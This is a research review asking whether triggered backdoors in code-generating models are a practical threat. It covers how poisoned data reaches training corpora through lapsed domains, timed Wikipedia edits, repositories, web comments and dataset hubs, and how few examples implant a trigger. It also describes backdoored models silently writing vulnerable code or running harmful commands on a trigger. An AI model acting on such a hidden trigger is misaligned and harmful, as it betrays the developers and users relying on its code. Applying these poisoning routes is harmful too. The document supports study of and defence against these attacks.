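# Are Triggered Backdoors in Code-Generating Language Models a Practical Threat?

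## What a triggered backdoor in a coding model is

Code-generating language models write, complete and edit software. Some suggest the next few lines in a programmer's editor. Others work as coding agents that read files, change code and run commands over many steps, often with little supervision. A triggered backdoor is a hidden behaviour that makes such a model write vulnerable code or run a harmful command when its input contains a pattern that an attacker chose in advance. Otherwise, the model acts normally.

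Suppose a developer asks a model to finish a web function that looks up a customer by name. Normally the model passes the name to the database as a separate value, which is safe. But when the phrase "legacy billing module" appears in a comment in the file, it pastes the name into the text of the database query. Both versions return the right customer, but the unsafe one also lets a visitor read other people's records by typing query code into the name field. Testing the model on a thousand files without the phrase would not reveal the problem.

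In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) first raised this question for code completion by getting editor autocompleters to suggest insecure settings in contexts they chose. Their attacker could change only the training files or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), not what the developer typed.

### Terms and measurements

In the example, the phrase in the comment is the trigger and the unsafe query is the payload, meaning whatever the attacker wants the model to produce. A trigger can also be a file path or a coding style. Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, in which they add or alter training examples so that the model learns to produce the payload when the trigger is present.

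NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a trigger must be rare in normal operation, since frequent misbehaviour would make users suspicious. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) complicates this requirement by distinguishing two kinds of trigger. One is a rare string, which the attacker has to place somewhere the model will read it. The other is an ordinary string, such as a folder path containing a company's name. Such a path is common on that company's machines and uncommon elsewhere, so the victim supplies the trigger and the attacker does not have to place it.

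Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, write a successful backdoor as two conditions. Let *x* be an ordinary input and *y* the right output for it. Write τ(*x*) for the same input with the trigger inserted, and π(*y*) for the output with the payload in it. The clean model has weights θ₀ and the backdoored model has weights θ\*. Then

$$f(x;\theta^*) \approx f(x;\theta_0)$$

$$f(\tau(x);\theta^*) = \pi(y)$$

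Normal output on *x* keeps the backdoor hidden, and the payload on τ(*x*) makes it useful to the attacker. Each condition has its own measurement. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered trials in which the payload appears, and the false-trigger rate (FTR) is the share of trials without the trigger in which it appears anyway:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr[f(\tau(x);\theta^*) = \pi(y)] \qquad \mathrm{FTR} = \Pr[f(x;\theta^*) = \pi(y)]$$

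The attack success rate (ASR) is measured on a model that is already poisoned, with the trigger already present, so it doesn't show how hard it was to poison the model or place the trigger.

Researchers also count success differently. Hu and colleagues count a run as a success if the model's output contains the harmful command. Syros and colleagues require that the command run and have its intended effect, and they report separately how often it merely appears. Another measure, Pass@k, is the share of prompts for which at least one of *k* sampled runs produces the payload. If a single run succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *k* succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a 5% chance per run becomes about 81% over 32 runs. Hu and colleagues defend their use of Pass@32 by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That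 is reasonable for an attacker who can wait, but a Pass@32 figure is not comparable to a single-run one.

The poison rate, the poisoned share of the training data, means little without its denominator. Hu and colleagues count tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, and their 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus comes to about 100 million poisoned tokens. Syros and colleagues count whole recorded agent sessions, and their 50% comes to roughly 1,200 poisoned sessions against 2,400 clean ones. They also add a matching harmless session for each poisoned one. With ρ as the stated rate and *c* harmless matches per poisoned session, the poisoned share of everything the model trains on is

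$$p_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\rho}{1 + (1 + c)\rho}$$

For ρ = 50% and *c* = 1 that is 25%, half the stated rate.

The wider literature uses terms even more loosely. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found that researchers use "stealthiness" both for poison that is hard to detect and for poison that makes up little of the data. They found "poisoning" used broadly too, and divided it into two types. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies data and the victim trains the model. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training and hands over a finished model, which gives the attacker far more freedom but requires a victim willing to take the model.

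### How a coding model is made, and where an attacker could enter

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text and code, mostly from the public web. No developer reads all of it, so an attacker can try to plant a backdoor by publishing something that the collectors will copy. Hu and colleagues assume an outside attacker who can only add documents to this collection, and who does not know the model's architecture, the rest of the data, the later training stages or the format in which users' requests will reach the model.

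Developers sometimes add another round of training on selected code. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) describes one such round, which trained existing open models on 2.6 billion tokens from 968 repositories (project folders) on the code-hosting site GitHub. The average repository makes up about 0.1% of the data, a much larger share than one project would typically have in a web-scale corpus. An attacker's main difficulty is therefore getting a repository selected, rather than contributing enough data.

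Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or agent. It includes fine-tuning, usually on example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic check rewards success. Public code reaches this stage too, although Hu and colleagues reasonably simplify their experiment by treating post-training data as private and usually safe. *CodeMidas* (2026), from Xiaomi and several universities, presents 5,545 reinforcement-learning tasks built from 3,185 open-source codebases, and the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the KwaiKAT team, describes rebuilding whole repositories as practice environments. Getting a project into such a collection helps an attacker less than it may seem, because the model attempts tasks inside the code and a test decides the reward, so it does not learn to reproduce the files as text. An attacker could also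 hide among the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which adds that the feasibility of this has had less study.

A company can host the finished model and sell access to it, in which case outsiders never hold the weights. Or it can release the weights as a checkpoint, a saved set that others can download and run, and anyone can then retrain the model and publish the result under a new name. Syros and colleagues study an attacker who releases a model the second way. The attacker chooses the training data, method, trigger and payload, uploads the checkpoint, and then has no control over who runs it. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) write in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that model developers typically release full-precision weights and leave community members to make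 the compressed versions that people run. They counted more than 1.8 million files in one common format for such versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in April 2026.

An agent also needs a harness, the software that assembles the model's context and carries out its actions. Claude Code and Codex CLI are examples. At each step, the harness gives the model its instructions, a list of available tools and the history so far. The model returns either a message or a tool call, a structured request to use a named tool with particular arguments. The harness executes the call, appends the result to the history and calls the model again. Text from files, web pages and program output enters the context through this loop, so a trigger in any of them can reach the model even when the user's request is harmless. The harness often runs with the user's privileges, in which case a payload in the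 form of a tool call has them too.

### What is not a backdoor of this kind

Several other problems also put bad code on a developer's machine. To distinguish most of them from a triggered backdoor, a tester can load only the model's weights into a clean harness, leaving out everything else that came with the model or reached it during use, and check whether the behaviour remains when the trigger appears.

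In prompt injection, the attacker writes instructions into something the model will read, such as a web page. The model may follow them because, as NIST explains, it receives instructions and data through the same channel. Unlike a backdoor, the attack is gone once the page is removed. The two can look alike from outside, since an attacker may also post a rare-string trigger on a web page. But an injected instruction can work on a clean model, while a trigger should have no effect on one. When Hu and colleagues gave triggered prompts to models they had pretrained without poison, those models never produced the payload.

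A model file can also carry ordinary malware. Some formats allow code to run when a program loads the file, and attackers can hide malicious bytes in the least significant bits of the weights. These hidden bytes stay with the weights, but they fail the test because it concerns behaviour and they don't change the model's output. The chat-template attack of Fogel and colleagues is closer to a true backdoor because it has a trigger and a payload, but it sits in the script that formats each prompt and disappears when the user replaces that script. Malicious code in an editor plugin likewise disappears when the user replaces the plugin. Schuster and colleagues note that an attacker might prefer the weights to an open-source plugin because reviewers can trace each line of the plugin's code to the person who wrote it, while changes to weights typically leave no such history.

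Ordinary insecure suggestions do remain in the weights, but they involve no attacker or trigger. They are very common. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier agents on 450 tasks built around 150 real vulnerabilities, with specifications that never mentioned security. The agents' code worked on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and passed the security tests on only 25.1%. The failure rate is probably well above that of everyday work, because the tasks come from places where programmers had already made mistakes and the selection favoured hard cases. Still, clean models write some vulnerable code, which complicates the measurement of any backdoor whose payload is vulnerable code. The false-trigger rate may start well above zero, and a high ASR proves little until someone runs the clean model on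 the same triggered prompts.

Invented package names are a similar case. Programmers install packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, by name from public registries. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register one of those names and wait for someone to install the package. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five 2026 models and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and that all five models invented 104 of the same names. The tendency to invent names is in the models' weights, but nobody had to put it there, and an attacker acts only after the model is finished.

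### What "practical" means

A backdoor that works in a laboratory is a practical threat only if five things hold together:

1. An attacker with realistic access can plant the trigger.
2. The link between trigger and payload survives whatever training follows.
3. The trigger occurs in use, because the attacker can place it or because the victim's own files contain it.
4. The output does harm. A developer accepts the flawed code and ships it, or a harness executes the command with enough privileges to matter.
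5. The backdoor escapes notice, and the whole attack costs less, or achieves more, than the alternatives.

A backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) and the access needed to plant it have to be judged for the same attacker. A high ASR achieved by someone who controlled half of a fine-tuning set doesn't show what someone who can only edit a web page could achieve. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed 271 AI practitioners and found that research on poisoning and backdoors often assumed attackers could alter an unrealistic share of the training data. The survey covers AI work in general and is old by the standards of coding agents, so it is more useful as a caution about interpreting poison rates than as evidence about current models.

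Standard measurements cover only part of the list. Fendley and colleagues set out six: attack success, performance on clean inputs, efficient use of poisoned examples, persistence, correct labelling of those examples, and stealthiness. These mainly concern survival and concealment, and none measures how often the trigger appears in real work or whether anyone ships the resulting code.

Cost is the easiest condition to overlook, because papers on backdoors seldom estimate what alternative attacks cost. Churilov estimates that finding invented package names on the scale of that study costs about $1,160 in model usage, and registering a name is free. Prompt injection can be even cheaper, since it may take only a paragraph of text where an agent will read it. A backdoor takes more effort than these attacks, so it is worthwhile only if it gives the attacker enough added control over whom to attack,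 when, and with what.

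## How an attacker's text reaches training data

Most poisoning research assumes that the attacker has already altered the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider could get data into one, and found two cheap ways, which exploit lapsed domain names and the timing of website archives. Neither leads directly to source code, so an attacker targeting code has to go through public repositories, web crawls or shared datasets.

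### Expired domains and timed edits

Some publishers distribute image datasets as lists of links and captions, and each user downloads the images from the sites that host them. If a site's owner lets the domain name lapse, anyone can register it and serve different images to everyone who later downloads the dataset.

Carlini and colleagues estimated the cost of this attack for ten datasets. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images. For $1,000, the share rose to at least 0.05%. The share was about 0.1% for another dataset, COYO-700M, on the day it was released. The researchers bought a few lapsed domains from each dataset, logged the requests, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. In a local simulation, altering 1,000 images caused a model to misclassify a chosen picture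 60% of the time.

Dataset maintainers can defend against this attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. Six of the datasets have since added hashes. But discarding every image that fails the check would remove much of the data. Of 2.9 million images still online from a dataset first released in 2018, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Carlini and colleagues also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, and found none.

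Code collections mostly avoid this problem. BigCode's *The Stack v2*, a large open collection of source code, lists identifiers for files held by Software Heritage, a non-profit archive. Users download the files from the archive, so buying an old domain doesn't help an attacker. The collection's successor includes the code itself.

The timing attack works on sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but AI developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when the archiving program reached it. Because the program started on known dates and went through the articles in a fixed order, Carlini and colleagues could predict, to within about half an hour, when it would reach most articles. They estimated from past revert times that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's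 articles, and into a median of 8.2% across the other languages they examined.

They made no edits, and they acknowledge that rate limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. But an attacker may need only a few hundred pages, and the edits are free. Wikipedia could make the attack much harder by archiving articles in random order, or by holding each snapshot for a day to include moderators' corrections. A bigger limitation for an attack on a coding model is that Wikipedia contains little code, so the edits would have to teach the trigger mostly through prose.

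### Public code repositories

Publishing code is much easier. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, released in 2026, draws on 224 million GitHub repositories. Its crawl, which ended in August 2025, included repositories with no stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, so an attacker needs only a free account and a public repository.

The project's files then go through filters. According to *UltraData-Code* (2026), these usually identify the programming language, screen licences and metadata, remove generated or sensitive content, and discard near-duplicates. None of them is designed to catch poisoned data, though some obstruct it far more than others.

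The licence filter does little to stop an attacker, because Hugging Face keeps only files with a permissive licence or none at all, and an attacker can choose the licence. The quality rules drop files with extremely long lines, large blocks of encoded data or very few letters, so code that looks ordinary passes them.

Deduplication is more of an obstacle. The Stack v3 breaks each file into overlapping five-token sequences and groups files whose sets of sequences overlap by at least 70%. It keeps one file per group for training, preferring the one from the repository with the most stars. This would reduce a thousand copies of a poisoned file to one, and it would normally discard a slightly altered version of a popular file and keep the original. New code avoids the second problem because it has no popular original. Deduplication mainly forces the attacker to write many different files, which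 language models have made easy.

Some developers also scan for malware. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) give one of the fullest public accounts of how a developer screens code data. They ran the antivirus program ClamAV over 654 million files and removed 59,442, or 0.009%. For the first version of The Stack, *StarCoder* (2023) reports that a scanner on Hugging Face flagged 654 files as unsafe, and warns that undetected malicious code might remain. Hugging Face gives a similar warning for The Stack v3 and does not mention a malware scan in its description of the cleaning steps.

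An antivirus scan would help only a little. Antivirus programs look for known malicious code, but a file that teaches a model to write an unsafe database query can be a working program with an ordinary bug.

Other developers use language models to judge quality. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes taking code from GitHub and web archives, removing duplicates, and then filtering the rest with a language model. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes training a small model to imitate a larger one's ratings, which makes it practical to rate every file. Such a model might detect a glaring vulnerability, but a good score for style and usefulness is weak evidence that the code is safe.

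An attacker can also post text on other people's projects. Lozhkov and colleagues trained on GitHub issues, which are public threads where users report bugs, and on pull requests, where contributors propose changes. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue on a well-known project, so an attacker's text can benefit from that project's reputation. They removed very short issues, comments from bots, and many threads with only one participant. They also replaced usernames with numbers, which protects privacy but makes it harder to trace a suspicious comment back to an account.

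Projects that build training tasks for coding agents tend to be more selective. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) drew on the repositories behind the 15,000 most-downloaded Python packages, plus 9,062 others with at least 500 stars and five contributors. A language model then rejected unsuitable repositories and low-quality pull requests. To pass these filters, an attacker would have to persuade the maintainers of an established project to accept a change, or make a new project look established.

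Stars are a weak barrier against the second approach. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes a malicious repository with 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspected fakes. That is well short of 500, but the scale of the faking suggests developers should not treat a star count as proof that anyone has examined the code. Package downloads and a history of accepted contributions probably take more effort to fake.

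### Web pages and comments

Coding models also learn from ordinary web pages, including tutorials and forum answers. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases about two billion pages at a time. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a comment an attacker posts on someone else's page would be captured in the archive and pass the filters applied afterward.

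The researchers looked for comment sections in 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers averaging about 38 words. They then processed the pages with the text extractor and filters behind Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. The percentages below give the share that passed each step, out of what reached it.

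| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---:|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents. The comparison shows how much of the web is exposed, but it is a poor forecast of an attack's size, because reaching that share would mean commenting on every page that has a comment section, about 68 million pages in a crawl of two billion.

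A small attack looks more feasible. The researchers set a target of 250 poisoned documents, which earlier experiments had found sufficient to plant a simple backdoor. At a success rate of 0.13%, reaching that target would take roughly 190,000 random pages, but an attacker would skip the majority, which have no comments. On pages with comments, about 4% of planted comments survive the remaining steps, so around 6,300 successful posts would leave 250 in the corpus, provided that the crawler visits every page.

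This estimate is optimistic for the attacker for two reasons. First, Graf and colleagues posted live comments only on their own test sites, so they did not measure how many real sites would block or delete the posts. They found separately that only 23% of pages with comments let people comment without an account. Second, the 250 documents in the earlier experiments were built around the trigger, whereas these would be other people's pages with a few dozen poisoned words in each.

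If the poison's share of tokens matters more than the number of documents, the attack is much harder. With roughly 50 tokens per comment and 4% of comments surviving, an attacker would need about 50 million posts to match the 100 million poisoned tokens in the main experiments of Hu and colleagues, and about 250,000 to match their lowest poison rate, 0.0005%. These figures are for a 100-billion-token corpus and would grow in proportion for a larger one.

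The filters do little against comments because they score whole pages, so a short comment passes or fails with the article it appears on. This also explains why the comments' survival rate did not rise significantly when Graf and colleagues had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds to improve their chances. Developers could cut the risk by removing comments before filtering, or by scoring them separately.

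Rewriting is a stronger obstacle, particularly for triggered backdoors. Some developers have a language model paraphrase web text into cleaner prose before training. After one such rewrite, a rare trigger string remained in only 6.7% of 300 documents, although the harmful answers attached to it survived in 70%. Plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore tends to break the link between trigger and payload, even though much of the other content survives. The researchers did not test a trigger that reads like normal text, such as a folder path, and rewriting may remove fewer of those. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* also describes rewriting code, but these figures come from paraphrased prose and may not hold for code.

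Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted comments to shift their preferences between rival companies. When the poison made up 0.1% of tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the attacker's choice 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After instruction tuning on clean data, the gap fell to 2.6 points. The experiment had no trigger and no code, so it provides little evidence of how well a backdoor would last, but it confirms that comment-like text can influence a model once it is in the corpus.

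An attacker can also build a website for the price of a domain and hosting. Propagandists already do this on a large scale. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 English-language pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. These pages contain propaganda rather than backdoors, but they show that a crawler will collect mass-produced text from a site set up to spread it.

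Text archived by Common Crawl may still not reach a model's training data. DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 the opening sentences of various articles to see whether it would continue them. The model reproduced almost verbatim an article from the Russian state outlet RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It did not reproduce material from another Russian influence site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them.

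Some planted text never reaches the filters. Common Crawl saves a page's raw code without running its scripts, so it does not capture articles that a site loads by script. It misses advertisements for the same reason. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million ad slots in Common Crawl and found no text ads.

### Datasets on public hubs

Many developers combine datasets from hubs such as Hugging Face instead of crawling for data themselves. *OctoLong* (2026), a project that trains models to handle long stretches of code, lists such a mix, including 2.3 million samples of GitHub issues and pull-request discussions, along with 2.8 million code samples that another team had filtered from The Stack v2.

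Uploading a dataset is free, but an attacker then has to persuade developers to choose it over collections from well-known organisations. Getting text into a source that those organisations already use is probably easier. One successful insertion can reach several models, because later users may rely on the original publisher's filters. Small specialised datasets are more exposed than large general ones. *OctoLong* also uses a set of about 182,000 scientific code samples across 178 research topics, or roughly 1,000 per topic, so a few dozen files could make up a noticeable share of the training data on one subject.

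### The objection that training data is closed

Some researchers on code models doubt that attackers can poison training data in practice, because commercial developers keep their data private. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, write that training data and pipelines are "typically inaccessible to external parties", which makes backdoors hard to plant during training. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!*, a paper for the 2026 software-engineering conference ICSE, criticises earlier work for the "strong and often unrealistic assumption" that attackers can poison fine-tuning data directly and developers will use it unawares. Both papers use the point to motivate a different attack. Chen and colleagues hide the backdoor in a customised assistant's instructions, and in the ICSE paper the attacker releases a poisoned model.

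The premise is largely right. Lozhkov and colleagues noted in 2024 that the companies behind GPT-4 and Gemini had not disclosed how they developed them, and that the makers of several downloadable coding models had not released their training data. But an attacker does not need access to a company's servers if the company copies public text onto them. The RT article in Llama 3.1 is good evidence that public text gets into a corpus whose contents are secret. The objection therefore fails for pretraining, because an attacker can influence the data without being able to see it.

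The ICSE paper's complaint covers only fine-tuning, where it is more convincing. Developers usually curate fine-tuning data privately, and when they draw on public code, as in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, an outsider's code has to pass much stricter selection.

Secrecy also makes a pretraining attack less reliable. Hu and colleagues assumed that their poison would enter the corpus. Graf and colleagues tested that step, but only on one open pipeline, and they caution that a large laboratory's crawlers and filters may behave differently. An attacker cannot practice against filters that outsiders have never seen, or find out how much of the text survived or whether a rewriting step removed the trigger. The attacker can first test the backdoor when the company releases the model, perhaps many months after posting the text. That uncertainty matters less to someone willing to poison widely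 and see which models respond than to someone who needs a particular company's next model to fail when triggered.

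## Planting a trigger through fine-tuning data

A small number of poisoned examples can have the most effect during fine-tuning, because the datasets are small and often cover a single task. Researchers have planted triggers at this stage with as few as nine poisoned examples and as many as several hundred. Much of that range comes from differences in dataset size, training settings and payload.

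### How a few examples teach a conditional rule

An attacker might want a model to write an unsafe database query whenever a file mentions the "legacy billing module". Each poisoned example would pair a file containing that phrase with an unsafe query. The rest of the fine-tuning set would have files without the phrase, and most of their queries would be safe.

During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token of the answer from everything before it, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce a loss. For an input *x* and an answer made up of *n* tokens, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the loss is

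$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

The training loss falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens in the example. The loss doesn't measure safety, so if the example contains an unsafe query, training treats that query as the correct answer.

The loss also makes each example raise the score of its target in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that target, so unlikely targets get the largest increases. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect. If a clean model gives a safe token a probability of 95%, the increase is proportional to 0.05. If it gives an unsafe token 0.1%, the increase is proportional to 0.999, about 20 times as large. A few poisoned examples can therefore influence the model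 out of proportion to their share of the data.

The model can reduce its loss on those examples by writing unsafe queries either everywhere or only after the phrase. Writing them everywhere would increase its loss on the clean files, so training on those files keeps pushing the model back towards safe queries. Writing them only after the phrase doesn't increase that loss, because the clean files don't contain the phrase.

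Rare triggers are easier to learn for the same reason. A rare word appears in few clean examples, so little in the training data ties it to ordinary output. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, tested this by putting 96 words into an otherwise fixed trigger. Rarer words gave higher attack success rates, though the correlation was modest (−0.11 to −0.40 across three models) and not statistically significant in one model. Words and symbols absent from the training data had above-average success rates in 17 of 18 tests. The researchers also conclude that rarer words cause fewer false triggers, but only the results for unseen words and symbols support this. Among the 96 words, rarity correlated weakly with more false triggers.

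A rare trigger can still be hard to plant if it is long and random. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained web-browsing agents on two 100-token triggers, one in ordinary language and one made of random-looking identifiers. With 5% of the data poisoned, the readable trigger worked 98.2% of the time and the random one 8.4%. Poisoning 25% of the data raised the random trigger's success rate to 59.0%. The researchers argue that a model needs more examples to recognise random strings because they lack the linguistic patterns it already knows.

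### Why clean look-alikes can strengthen a trigger

Clean examples keep the payload from appearing in every response, and sometimes the trigger does not work without them. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, without any clean examples. The copy still answered ordinary questions in English, even when the prompt mentioned Michael.

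Next they added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the control prompts. Extra training doesn't explain the change, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4% of the time.

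The experiment relies on an unusual effect in which a model passes on a trait, through unrelated data, to a copy with the same starting weights. But clean data also helped plant a trigger without that effect. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for the name of a bird from a user named Michael, each answered with a name that had fallen out of use since 1838. When Michael asked the model general questions, at most 10% of its answers were in a 19th-century manner. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current names, to the training data raised this to 71.9%.

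Their explanation is that the poisoned data is ambiguous. Every poisoned list contains both the name Michael and the number-list format, so the model could associate German with either. The format makes up much more of the input than the name, so a small adjustment tied to the format is enough to fit the data, and training favours small adjustments. An ordinary question contains the name but not the format, so the model answers in English. The clean lists have the same format but were not influenced by the German instruction, so only the name separates the two groups.

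Clarke and colleagues express this as a regression model. The share of the trait that carries over to new prompts containing the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. The formula also implies that clean data can't make an attack work if there are too few poisoned examples, and in the German experiment Qwen3-8B needed about 500. It does not explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes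 work without clean ones.

In an experiment with a small image classifier, researchers added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The patch then made the classifier misread new images of those digits, whether or not the training data also included clean images. Without clean images, the patch caused only 9.8% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s to be read as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. By analogy, an attacker who poisons only database functions may not need similar clean examples for the trigger to work on other database functions, but may need them for it to work on other kinds of code.

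A developer's own data can supply the contrast, so mixing in clean examples of the same task isn't always a safeguard. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero. In a separate experiment with training examples of cheating a grader, adding closely matched clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7%, while adding ordinary coding instructions raised it only to 8.8%. These results come from two models with four and eight billion parameters, and none of the experiments tried to make a model write vulnerable code. But they are good evidence that a suspicious dataset shouldn't be considered safe just because a model trained on it alone behaves normally.

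### The first attacks on code completion

Schuster and colleagues were already using contrast deliberately in 2020. They trained two autocompleters on 2,800 popular Python repositories. One used GPT-2, an early transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), and the other used Pythia, an older kind of network. For a general attack, they added 800 files containing an insecure setting wherever the code required a certain choice, such as which encryption mode to use, so that the choice itself was the trigger.

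After training, GPT-2's top suggestion for the encryption mode was the insecure one in every test file, up from none. Its top suggestion for the version of a secure-connection protocol was insecure in 90.5% of files, up from 2.2%. Pythia was harder to poison. It never gave the insecure encryption mode as its top suggestion, and it gave the insecure protocol version in 39.5% of files.

The researchers then tried to confine the attack to one project. They trained GPT-2 with 3,000 insecure files that contained text typical of the target project, and 3,000 secure files that did not. The insecure encryption mode became the top suggestion in 49.5% of the project's files, but also in 22.0% of files elsewhere. When they fine-tuned the finished model directly on a smaller set of such files, the rates were 73.6% in the project's files and 0.3% elsewhere. An attacker who controls the training can therefore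 get a much more precise trigger than one who only contributes data.

*TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used longer payloads and fine-tuned models that could already write code. With 0.2% of the fine-tuning set poisoned, a 350-million-parameter model produced insecure code at least once in ten tries on 41.9% of relevant prompts, averaged over four vulnerabilities. Moving the poison from working code into comments barely changed the rate (41.3%), so the model could learn a payload from text that would never run and then write it as code.

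The attack that gives the paper its name leaves part of the payload out of the training data. The examples instead teach the model to fill the gap by copying a word from elsewhere in the file. When a developer later uses the model, their own file supplies the missing word. The success rate fell to 20.4% because the model had to learn a substitution rule rather than a fixed piece of code.

All these figures are Pass@10. With fifty samples instead of ten, the 41.9% figure rose only to 56.9%, whereas it would have reached about 93% if every prompt had been equally vulnerable. The backdoor evidently worked well for some prompts or vulnerabilities and hardly at all for others, which limits how much an attacker gains from more samples.

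### When twenty examples are enough

The most systematic study of training conditions is that of Wang and colleagues, presented at the software-engineering conference ASE in 2025. They used code summarisation, in which a model reads a Java function and writes a short description of it. The payload was a fixed sentence saying that the function safely loads training data, whatever the code really did. They compared three triggers:

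- a fixed line of code that never runs
- a similar line assembled from a template, so that it varied between examples
- a comment that another model wrote to suit the surrounding code

The researchers fine-tuned three small models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, on 10,000 functions. Poisoning one function had no effect. Somewhere between three and nine poisoned functions, the attack's success rate rose from zero to more than 80% for every combination of model and trigger except PLBART with the generated comment. The false trigger rate stayed below 0.1%.

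To study poison rates below 0.01%, they kept the number of poisoned functions at 20 and enlarged the dataset. They chose 20 because half of the repositories in their source data contribute at least that many functions, so a single poisoned repository could supply them all. The table gives the attack success rates for the two largest datasets.

| Trigger | CodeT5, 300,000 functions | CodeT5, 454,451 functions | CodeT5+, 300,000 functions | CodeT5+, 454,451 functions |
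|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed line | 82.9% | 2.2% | 61.1% | 2.9% |
| Line from a template | 51.8% | 14.1% | 10.3% | 0.2% |
| Generated comment | under 2% | 0% | 49.4% | 0.02% |

A success rate of 82.9% is remarkable when only 20 of 300,000 examples (0.007%) are poisoned. However, PLBART never produced the payload when fine-tuned on datasets of 100,000 functions or more, and the attack mostly failed on the other two models as well with the full set of 454,451. The paper's abstract calls this last case a successful backdoor, which overstates success rates between 0% and 14.1%. Chance may also play a large part, because CodeT5's success rate with the template trigger was only 10% at 250,000 functions, lower than at 300,000.

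The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, until there was enough clean data to overwhelm them. At the same poison rate of 0.01%, one example in 10,000 had no effect, while 20 in 200,000 planted all three triggers in both CodeT5 and CodeT5+.

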